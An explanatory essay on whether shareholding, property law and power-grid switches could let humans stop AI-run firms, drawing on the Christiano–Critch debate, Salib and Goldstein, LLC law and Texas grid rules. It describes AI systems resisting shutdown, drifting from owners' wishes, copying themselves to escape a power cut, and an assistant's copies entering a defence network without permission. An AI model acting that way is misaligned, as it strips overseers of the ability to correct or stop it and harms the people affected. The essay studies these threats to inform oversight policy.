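Christiano's main question about Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* was why the shareholders end up with nothing. If each firm's AI system were aligned with the owners, meaning that it tried to do what they wanted, the firm would still automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as its rivals. But it would give the proceeds to its shareholders or spend them as the shareholders asked. Christiano also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain what was going on to the story's "concerned and overwhelmed" board members.

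Critch answered that the board would already have given up those conversations. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, and the directors' corrections keep its decisions close to what they want. But check-ins take time, and rivals that skip some of them move faster, so the board tells its system to act without asking. It does this even if the system warns that its decisions will then suit the directors less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but a board that stopped alone would fall behind, and antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on how to run their businesses. Each concession makes the firm a little less responsive to the people it serves, though none looks reckless on its own.

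Christiano didn't accept that such a system was ever aligned. He said that a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what she really wants is a standard example of misalignment. So is a system that takes her property and gives it back on request only if she has supervised it every day. He expects this result if people make no progress on alignment and put systems built with today's methods in charge of companies, and he thinks the remedy is to fix the system.

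Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding numbers close to 1 up to 1. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of a firm's alignment with its owners, almost none would remain, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation assumes that nobody ever restores what a decision loses. A firm that returned its owners' money whenever they asked could make many slightly wrong decisions without the errors compounding in this way.

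Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work a check-in takes. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the system needs only light correction, and Critch is right to call it slightly misaligned. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system was never very loyal, and Christiano's description fits better. If check-ins take little work, a government could also require them of every firm at once without slowing the economy much, which would remove the advantage that made boards drop them.

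Shareholders might be able to arrange something similar without a government. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are among the largest investors in most big American companies, including direct competitors, and could ask every board to keep its check-ins. That would reach a whole sector at once, but the legal risk would remain. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the three managers, alleging that they had used their holdings in competing coal companies to cut output.

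### What it costs to save less

Another reason Critch expected shareholders to lose is that he thinks firms whose only aim is to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that spend some of their resources on human purposes. Christiano replied that the effect is real but very slow. He estimated that if people on average save 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%, her share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

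On the simplest assumptions, the loss is smaller than that. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, her wealth grows 95/99, or about 96%, as fast as the economy. When the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, her wealth has grown by a factor of *G* to the power 95/99, and her share of the economy has changed by a factor of *G* to the power −4/99. After the economy has grown 10,000-fold, she keeps about 69% of her original share and is almost 7,000 times richer. Her share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

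The formula also covers people who save much less.

| Growth rate of her wealth, as a percentage of the economy's | Part of her original share that remains after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in her own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 9,100-fold |
| 96% (Christiano's saver) | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 0.02% | 1.6-fold |

Christiano is right that owners who spend a little wouldn't soon be crowded out by machines that spend nothing. He added that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that losses from war would be far larger. But few people save 95% of their income. American households have recently saved about 5% of their after-tax income. Someone who spent half the income from her capital would become about a hundred times richer but keep only 1% of her original share of the economy.

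The example also leaves out control, which depends on voting thresholds, so a modest loss of share can matter a great deal. If human shareholders began with 60% of the votes and kept 69% of that stake, they would have about 41% and could no longer elect the board if all the other shareholders opposed them. Special voting shares like Zuckerberg's could prevent this if someone set them up early.

Finally, the arithmetic assumes that firms pay their owners what they owe, and Critch and Christiano disagree about whether firms would. The example therefore shows how slowly shareholders would lose ground if firms stayed honest with them, but it gives no reason to think that firms would.

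### Whether owning capital keeps humans in charge

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would leave nearly all wealth with whoever was richest when it arrived, or with those heirs who saved the most. Until now, they say, capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can do any job, extra capital would stay useful and nothing would correct the growing inequality. The share of income going to owners of capital, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would approach 100%.

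Trammell and Patel worry about which humans would own everything. They recommend a progressive tax on capital, with strong international coordination because owners could easily build the next robot factory in another country. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder version, in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser and earns the same return, so wealth shares stay roughly where they were. Trammell and Patel think the rich would keep earning higher returns, because the fastest-growing firms stay private and sell shares mainly to large investors.

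Their figures are relevant to the switch-off argument even if their forecast is wrong. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. So the people with most of the votes gain the most when the firms keep running, while many of those who would want a firm stopped own no shares in it.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi grants that the essay's conclusion follows from its assumptions but objects to several that it leaves unstated. The essay assumes that humans will remain the main owners of capital, that they will make sensible decisions about it while surrounded by more capable minds, and that the law will respect their claims indefinitely and at any scale. He finds it odd that the essay discusses charitable trusts as a growing store of wealth but not AI systems. If AI systems may own property, he expects them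 to end up with all of it, because the best investors would be AI systems told to invest.

Beren had made a fuller case for that outcome more than a year earlier. He compares human owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who held most of the capital and much of the political power but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Wealth moved from farmland into factories and railways, which the landowners hadn't built. He thinks diversifying wouldn't have saved them, because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. Investors also can't tell how much a new business will earn, so they can't charge its founders the full value of their money, and the founders keep the difference. If even 1% of new value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks toward zero.

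Owners whose wealth grows more slowly than the economy eventually lose most of their share, but the speed depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If the original owners' wealth grows 99% as fast as the economy, they still have 91% of their original share after 10,000-fold growth. If it grows half as fast, they have 1% of it. Beren thinks incumbents have historically captured less than half of the value, which would put them near the 1% end of that range. But the newcomers who overtook the landowners were other people, who could own their factories. Human owners as a group would lose out in the same way only if the newcomers were AI systems that kept what they earned.

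Trammell and Patel assume the opposite. They agree with Beren that young firms grow fastest and that most investors can't buy into them, but they expect this source of new fortunes to disappear because the entrepreneurs of an automated economy would be machines that somebody owns. The dispute is therefore over whether an AI system that founds a company owns it or belongs to someone who does, which is partly a matter of property law. Beren sees little commercial reason to build systems that answer to nobody, but he thinks mistakes, hostile people and gradually increasing autonomy could produce them.

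When *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers argued over what had happened to the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and others answered that revolution and land reform had wiped out most of the class. Another reader made a stronger objection by imagining an industrial revolution in which a fixed fraction of the industrialists and workers devoted themselves to enriching the aristocracy. He argued that human owners would be in that position, and would keep most of the capital, if alignment were good enough. This argument is close to Christiano's answer to Critch and depends on the same unsolved technical problem.

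Humans could stay rich without being able to stop an AI-run firm. Beren agrees that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, and he expects most humans to become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. He also thinks the practical point of no return could come long before humans lose their majority of the shares, once the AI systems that run the companies are making the decisions.

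## Property law when the owner may not be human

A shareholder whose company ignores her can take it to court. If she wins, the order works because a bank freezes the company's account or a sheriff changes its locks. Ownership can therefore stop an AI-run firm only if the firm has an owner who can go to court, and only while courts and police still enforce the owner's rights, neither of which is certain in an economy of AI-run firms.

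### Why AI systems might respect human property

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether they obey the law. He compared living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree with few skills to sell in her new country looks for low prices, people she likes and neighbours who won't rob her, but she needn't share her neighbours' values. Hanson argued that humans could likewise live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots kept the peace among themselves under the same law that protected people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that humans already use trade, contracts and treaties to live beside strangers, and that this only requires the strangers to be similar enough to use them too.

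His argument depends on that shared law. Millions of AI-run firms trading with each other would need somebody to enforce contracts and punish theft. If the courts that did this also protected human shareholders, robbing the shareholders would weaken rules that the firms relied on.

Katja Grace, a researcher who at first doubted Hanson, explains why such a system might be stable in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority has to recruit allies who hold most of the power, and anyone he approaches might report him. Potential recruits also have to worry that a successful robbery would make the next one easier and that they might be its victims. Both deterrents could work among machines because neither requires kindness. On this account, weak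 humans can still be safe if power is spread over many AI systems and no small group of them can overpower the rest.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base their case on trade between AI systems and people. Today an AI system is its maker's property. If the system's goals differ somewhat from the company's, the company will want to retrain it or switch it off, and a capable system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The payoffs below are invented but follow that pattern.

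| One side's choice | Its payoff if the other side keeps the peace | Its payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans could then trade computing power for a cure for a cancer, for example, and there would be billions of such bargains. If trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, that payoff rises to 6, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives only 5.

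They don't think a bare right not to be switched off would achieve this, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AI systems grew stronger, and because it would help one side only by making the other worse off. They also concede that no court could enforce a pact between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue.

In the table, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. If trade adds only 1, peace yields 4 and striking first is again the better choice. How much trade adds depends on what people have to sell.

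### Law among the strong

Salib and Goldstein answer that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts a thousand times faster than a person and cleans floors twice as fast. An hour it spends cleaning is an hour of lost drafting, so it gains by paying a person to clean. This holds as long as the AI system's time is scarce. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the cleaner a wage she can live on, and building another cleaning robot may cost less than paying her.

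A person's land could also be worth more to an AI-run firm than anything they sell. Grace starts from the problem that a powerful agent dealing with one weak person would take that person's property whenever it was worth more than the resources needed to steal it plus whatever they might go on to produce. Only the threat of punishment by others changes that calculation, so the weak person's protection depends mostly on shared law.

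A powerful group can keep property law for its own members while denying its protection to a weaker group. In the 1820s the Cherokee Nation had a written constitution, farmed, traded with its neighbours and used American courts. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia distributed the land to settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the US Army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west. Thousands died. Property law continued to work among the settlers, and lottery winners received deeds that they could sell or defend in court.

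Grace most fears a clear line like the one between Cherokee and settler. If everyone can see where the law might stop applying, potential robbers can expect others on their side to join in without being recruited. They also have less reason to fear being next, since the robbery looks like a special case. She therefore wants many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures to blur the boundary, and trade and friendship across it. She thinks it would be "terrible" to give humans and robots different laws from the start.

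Kindness may also protect people's property more than Hanson allows. Grace points out that most societies' restraint from robbing their elderly is weak evidence for the power of law, since people sympathize with the old. People also expect to become old, whereas no AI system expects to become human. She thinks a better test is whether law protects people the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks it usually does to some degree, though she hasn't studied the question closely. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects to Hanson on different grounds, arguing that an AI that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that merely traded with them.

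### States that no longer need their people

A state can use human courts and police to protect its citizens' property whatever the AI systems want. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states do so because they have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who wanted a motivated army and an educated workforce had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security services, and they could stand by while someone overthrew him.

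Oil states show what can happen when that need weakens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from outside the domestic economy, such as from oil exports. A government that collects little tax from its citizens faces fewer demands from them about how it spends money. It can also buy the loyalty of the groups that could remove it, such as the army and leading families. This pattern underlies the warning by Kulveit and colleagues about taxes on AI firms.

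*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) reproduces a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can collect from labour as a share of GDP. The formula is (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)), where *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes on it rise. If *ε* is 0.5, for illustration, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income and under 10% when capital receives 90%. It falls to about 1% when capital receives 99%, at which point government revenue hardly depends on whether citizens work.

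The evidence on whether oil wealth weakens democracy is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in who pays for the state. But Norway still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse, vote and serve in the police, and oil replaced only some of their taxes. If AI replaced the workers and soldiers as well, institutions would come under more pressure than they have in any oil state.

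Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they lose the incentive. They propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, charged only when a final consumer buys the service. This bears on the oil comparison, because a government that relied on this tax would need people with money to spend, and so would keep one reason to care about their incomes. A tax on the profits of firms that sell only to each other wouldn't provide that reason. Kulveit and colleagues warn more generally that if people live on payments from the state, the state gains economic power over them.

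The switch-off argument requires the state to protect a shareholder's property from theft and also to enforce her right to close a profitable AI-run firm. Enforcing that right means siding against a firm whose taxes help fund the courts. In an economy with a few such firms, this costs the treasury almost nothing. But a government that drew most of its revenue from them would have a reason to make closing them difficult, and it could do so with an ordinary statute, without taking anybody's shares.

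### A company with no members

If courts kept enforcing property law for everybody, they would also protect a firm that no one owned from people who wanted to close it. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already allows such a firm. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a kind of business whose owners are called members. An LLC doesn't need a board, and its members can set most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement.

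In Bayern's scenario, a founder sets up an LLC as its only member. She writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides. She transfers the software, computers and some money to the company, then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but it has no members, and the software directs it.

The obstacle to a memberless LLC is a model statute, adopted by many states, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override. Delaware's statute fits his argument less well, since it generally ends a memberless LLC unless somebody joins within a set period. A variant avoids the problem by making two LLCs each other's only member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes, and courts would have to settle the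 matter.

Companies without owners already exist. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no shareholders, controls most of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. But a foundation has human board members, and a public authority supervises them. Bayern's company would have neither, unless a state required them.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, warned about Bayern's idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because fear of prison or death restrains human criminals but not software. The software could trade and accumulate wealth behind a company's legal identity. Governments would struggle to respond because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a state or country with looser rules. States earn fees from registering companies, so some would probably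 welcome those run by software. LoPucki proposed banning algorithms from running businesses.

His point about ignorance is still true. A Delaware LLC's founding certificate needs only the address of its registered office and the name and address of an agent who receives legal papers. A 2021 law required most small companies to report their true owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

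People would still have some ways to put pressure on a memberless company. It has to pay fees and keep a registered agent, and a state can dissolve it if it doesn't. Creditors can sue it, and a court can freeze its bank account. But it has no shareholders who could vote to stop it, so people would have to rely on the state.

### The Tornado Cash ruling

In 2024 an American appeals court considered what the state can do about software that nobody controls. The software, Tornado Cash, is a set of smart contracts (programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain) that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to a new address, with a mathematical proof showing that they made a deposit but not which one. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the core contracts, in a procedure that more than 1,000 volunteers joined. From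 then on nobody could alter the contracts, switch them off or stop anyone from using them.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including hundreds of millions that North Korean hackers had stolen. The Treasury relied on a 1977 statute that lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in November 2024. The court held that property is something a person can own, and that nobody can own code that nobody can control or keep others from using. Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were therefore not property, so the Treasury could not block them under the statute. The court left it to Congress to fill any gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions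 in March 2025.

The ruling has limited relevance to AI-run firms, because an advanced AI system needs specialised chips in buildings that belong to someone, whereas thousands of computers run Ethereum's contracts for small fees. A memberless LLC would be a legal entity that the government could name in an order, and a court could treat the LLC's servers and bank account as its property. The ruling also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it interprets one statute. But an AI-run firm that kept its money in unchangeable contracts could put those contracts beyond this kind of sanction, which would help it avoid a freeze.

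After the government sanctioned Tornado Cash, the software host GitHub removed its code, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze funds at the listed addresses. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that use fell immediately and stayed lower, although some people continued. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, though it couldn't agree on two more serious charges. The sanctions and prosecutions punished developers and deterred most users, but they couldn't stop the contracts, which kept running throughout.

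### Keeping a human owner behind each AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, meant to prevent ownerless firms. AI systems would manage the A-corp, but identifiable humans would own it, and a public registry would record the owners and any change of ownership. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

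The proposal responds to the difficulty of finding out which AI did something. In the paper's example, a homeowner lets an AI assistant improve her internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and some of these agents connect to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, several of the AI agents no longer exist. With an A-corp, every action would need a digital signature that banks and suppliers could check against the registry. The managing system would hold a master key and could issue narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Investigators could trace a signature back to the A-corp and its human owner.

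Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to give AI systems a reason to behave. An AI system needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp's money pays for it, so a court that fines the A-corp makes it harder for its AI managers to achieve their goals. A model that copied itself out of a lab would face a similar limit. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, do nothing until they run on chips, and a copy without a registered A-corp would struggle to buy them. This assumes that sellers of computing power check the registry. Arbel and colleagues would make the checks compulsory, because some sellers would prefer not to know whether a buyer is registered. In a production web that owned its own data centres, the AI-run firms would be checking one another.

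An A-corp has a registered human owner, but that person needn't direct anything. Whoever holds the master key could spend the A-corp's assets and settle its lawsuits, and the paper suggests that managers might pay other AI systems by letting them spend some of the A-corp's resources on their own goals. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as in an ordinary company, so someone could be paid to register as the owner and never look at the accounts. For the switch-off argument, the most important rule would let the registered owner cancel the master key at any time, without the managing system's consent. A legislature could easily include this rule in the design.

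### What a ban on AI ownership would stop

The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. No other state recognises an AI system as a person, so AI systems can't own anything there either, but the laws make it harder for courts in these three states to change that. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, holding bank accounts, or serving as directors or managers of a company. It went to a House committee, and it lapses unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends on 31 December 2026. A similar Missouri bill lapsed when the 2025 session ended.

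A ban on AI systems owning property in their own names would prevent them from building up legally protected fortunes. Beren disagrees with Trammell and Patel about who would own the new firms of an automated economy. Under a ban, an AI founder's earnings would belong to some person or company, as Trammell and Patel assume.

Barring AI from owning property or managing companies would do much less about control. In Bayern's arrangement the LLC holds the property, so a rule against AI ownership wouldn't apply. Ohio's rule against AI managers would, but a company could appoint a human manager who signed whatever the software recommended. American courts also generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to how it is run, so a firm could register in another state. Some assets can be controlled without legal title. Anyone who knows the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can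 spend the money in it, whether or not a court considers them its owner. Most AI-run firms in the failure stories wouldn't be affected, because their shareholders are still human, even though those shareholders no longer direct them.

A ban may also have drawbacks. Salib and Goldstein think that denying AI systems property removes their main reason to prefer trade to conflict. A ban would also draw the kind of legal line between humans and machines that Grace warns against, although this one would favour humans. Both worries concern AI systems far more capable and independent than Luna. If such systems arrived, a legislature could repeal the ban, which would be much easier than taking property back from AI systems that already had it.

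*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AI systems rights would create no substantive obstacle in American law to shutting them down, because courts already balance rights against public safety. Courts also require fair procedures before the state takes something away, which could slow a shutdown, but the law allows exceptions for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy rotten food before any hearing.

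The rights proposed in *Against Coercion* (2026) would be much harder to reconcile with a shutdown. An AI system would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and that ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. If this became law, the owner of a data centre might not be able to turn off an AI tenant that had stopped paying.

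## Land and electricity

A utility can disconnect a building without knowing who owns the company inside it or waiting for a court to decide what an AI system may own. Even the memberless company that Shawn Bayern described would need electricity.

But a power cut affects everyone in a building, and an AI-run firm may not have a building to itself. The AI manager of the kitchenware warehouse runs on rented servers, probably in the same building as servers used by hospitals, banks and other shops. Cutting the building's power would stop all of them, and the cloud company could restart the warehouse's manager in another city within minutes. Cutting power is more precise against a firm, or a group of firms, that fills a whole data centre, as the largest AI developers do.

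### From the power line to the chip

A large data centre usually takes its power from a high-voltage line under a connection agreement with the local utility. The agreement sets how much the site may draw and when the utility may cut it off, for instance for unpaid bills. A substation at the site lowers the voltage, and the power passes through batteries to the racks of servers. If the line fails, the batteries power the servers for a few minutes, which is more than enough time for diesel generators to start. The generators run as long as they have fuel. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings the industry uses, asks for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for a day or two.

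| Switch | Who can open it | Authority | How long the chips keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker on the incoming line | The utility, from a control room or by hand | Connection agreement, or the grid operator's order in an emergency | Until the backup fuel runs out, often a day or two |
| Diesel deliveries | The fuel supplier | Its contract, or a government order | Until the tanks are empty |
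| Valve on a gas pipeline, if the site has gas turbines | The pipeline company | Its contract, safety rules or a government order | Minutes, unless the site has another source |
| Breakers inside the building | The site's staff, or firefighters | The owner's instructions, or fire law | They stop at once |

Suppose a site draws 100 MW and the utility disconnects it. The site needs 2.4 million kWh a day. A large diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons per kWh, so the site would burn about 168,000 gallons a day. An American road tanker holds around 9,000 gallons, so one would have to arrive every 75 minutes or so, day and night. To last a month without deliveries, a firm would need tanks for about five million gallons.

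Stopping the fuel deliveries could therefore also shut the site down, and the convoy would be hard to hide. But this would be slow: with two days of fuel in the tanks, an AI system that wanted to escape the shutdown would have two days to copy itself to computers elsewhere, unless somebody also cut the site's data cables. Stopping the chips sooner would require getting the staff to shut off the generators, or getting past the staff to do it.

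Some sites have much less protection against a power cut. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had left out backup generators and batteries for the AI chips at a new data centre in Atlanta, because the local grid was reliable enough without them. If the utility cut the power there, the chips would stop immediately.

### What Texas lets its grid operator do

In 2025 the Texas legislature responded to a rush of data centres and the memory of a 2021 winter storm by passing Senate Bill 6, which sets rules for cutting off large electricity users. During the storm, in February 2021, millions of households lost power for days while nearby industrial sites kept running, according to Utility Dive. The bill's main provisions concern the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90% of the state's demand.

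Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to be able to cut off customers that connect directly to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025. The necessary equipment must be in place before the customer connects. Utilities may use this power during "firm load shed", the forced blackouts that a grid operator orders when supply can't meet demand. Utility Dive gives a threshold of 75 MW for this duty, but the subsection that creates it contains no size limit. The subsection exempts some industrial customers and gas facilities that the state classes as critical. Gas wells that supply power stations need electricity themselves, so cutting them off could deepen a blackout.

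The 75 MW figure comes from other parts of the law, one of which covers new sites of that size whose backup generators can carry at least half their demand. When ERCOT has used up nearly all its other tools, it can have the utility require such a site either to start its generators or to use less power. A data centre can comply by switching to diesel, without stopping its chips. The legislature wanted to free electricity for everyone else, and the switch does that even though the computing continues.

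Texas's arrangements for cutting power to large customers were still incomplete in late 2026. In August, ERCOT's *89th Legislative Session* (2026) listed the requirement to make new high-voltage customers interruptible as "Not Started", because ERCOT was waiting for direction from the state's Public Utility Commission. Some breaker requirements already existed, and the commission was considering whether to add more. ERCOT's *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) invited companies to an October meeting about how ERCOT might issue curtailment orders to sites with backup generators and to sites that share land with a power plant.

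Regulators have moved faster on individual projects. In July 2026 the commission approved a 260 MW AI data centre next to a Texas wind farm on the condition that it could shed its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physical disconnection if necessary. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when it can. Utility Dive reports that the developer, Crusoe, called forcing the whole site offline disproportionate, but the commissioners largely rejected the argument.

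The commission has also voted 5–0 to let ERCOT disconnect data centres that drop off the grid during brief disturbances, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. When many large users disconnect at once, the sudden surplus of power can knock generators offline too.

All these powers are meant to protect the grid, and none allows ERCOT to disconnect a site because an AI-run firm inside it is hurting people. That would take a new law or an emergency power, though a government could instead order the AI's developer to switch it off. But a breaker installed for winter storms can cut power just as well for any other reason. Installing the breakers is the slow part, and a legislature could add the legal authority in a few lines.

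Regulators could also put a check on AI-run firms in the contract between a data centre and its utility. In November 2026 the commission's staff proposed a standard connection agreement for large users, with comments due on 14 December. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the draft provides for audits and lets ERCOT reassign a customer's share of transmission capacity in some circumstances. The staff also asked whether to forbid customers from transferring the agreement. Without such a rule, an approved company could pass its connection to an AI-run firm that regulators had never examined.

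### The 2026 pause

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped reviewing large projects and stopped giving new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. Its queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, totalling 474 GW, over five times Texas's record peak demand. Much of that demand was speculative. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 GW, from its first group study.

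Texas's pause on data centre approvals had large gaps from the start. It didn't cover sites that make their own power, or those between 25 and 75 MW, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). El Paso, where companies have been building several large data centres, is outside ERCOT's territory, according to KETR's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). The pause also didn't affect sites already running, of which the Texas Tribune had counted at least 335.

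On 21 September Abbott tried to close part of the gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished its audit (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). The order could reach sites with their own gas turbines, which need air permits. The agency resumed normal reviews eight weeks later, on 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's reports were due. The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, citing Politico). The pause on grid connections was apparently still in force at the end of November.

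Abbott wanted to protect residents' electricity bills and water, not to guard against runaway AI. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election, has promised a moratorium of her own for the same reasons. That both rivals supported a moratorium suggests that public pressure can make a government impose one even in a state that courts the industry. The case also shows that a state can block new connections within a day, but only for projects that still need its permission.

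Through the audit, Texas learned more about the companies it might one day want to disconnect. When the utility commission surveyed 377 data-centre companies about water and power, only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Once a connection depended on answering, ERCOT heard from 95% of the projects in the governor's audit, a somewhat different group. Applicants had to disclose who ultimately controls the site, according to Bavto (2026) in *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*, which a Delaware company can keep from the public. Texas will also keep most of this information from the public, since by early December only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

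### Power plants behind the fence

Companies build their own power plants mainly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. In early 2026 Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, counted 46 planned American data centres that would generate power on site. Together they would have a capacity of 56 GW, about 30% of all the data-centre capacity planned in the country. Developers will probably cancel some of them, as they do with projects in ERCOT's queue, but Kern's examples from Texas suggest that projects with their own power are among the most likely to go ahead. One example is a gas plant that Chevron plans for Microsoft with no grid connection.

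A site that never connects to the grid generally avoids ERCOT's connection process, although it may still have to register with the state, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). No grid operator could disconnect such a site, but it could be stopped by closing the valve on its gas pipeline. Gas is bulky, so few sites could store enough to last long, and a turbine without gas stops within minutes. This makes a gas-fired site easier to stop than a grid-connected site with two days of diesel. However, the valve would be controlled by a pipeline company instead of a public grid operator, whose staff practise cutting off customers. The pipeline company may have a long contract with the site and no instructions for such a case. If one company owned the wells, the pipeline and the turbines, a government would have to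 deal with that company, much as it would with Critch's web of firms that supply each other.

Other power sources depend less on deliveries that could be withheld. A nuclear reactor runs for 18 months to two years between refuellings, and a solar farm with batteries needs no fuel, so stopping either one means sending people to the site.

Air permits are a weaker check than they look. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began running its data centre in Memphis partly on gas turbines brought in on trailers. Environmental groups counted as many as 35 turbines, which xAI argued didn't need permits because they were temporary. The county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the first arrived. The county could have sued to stop them, but the city's leaders wanted the investment.

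Texas is also giving developers reasons to leave the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that the July order for the wind-farm site in effect requires a data centre to have full backup capacity, enough to carry its load off-grid for a meaningful time, though he called this an "untested assumption". Abbott wants legislation that would encourage data centres to bring their own generation, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). That would protect households from higher bills and shortages, but it would also make the sites harder to turn off, which the debate in Texas has hardly touched on.

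Under one Texas rule, large customers can connect sooner if they agree to let ERCOT reduce their supply when local lines are full. A state that wanted to keep its ability to cut off electricity could extend this rule by offering the fastest connections to sites that accept disconnection and limit their backup power.

### Data centres in orbit

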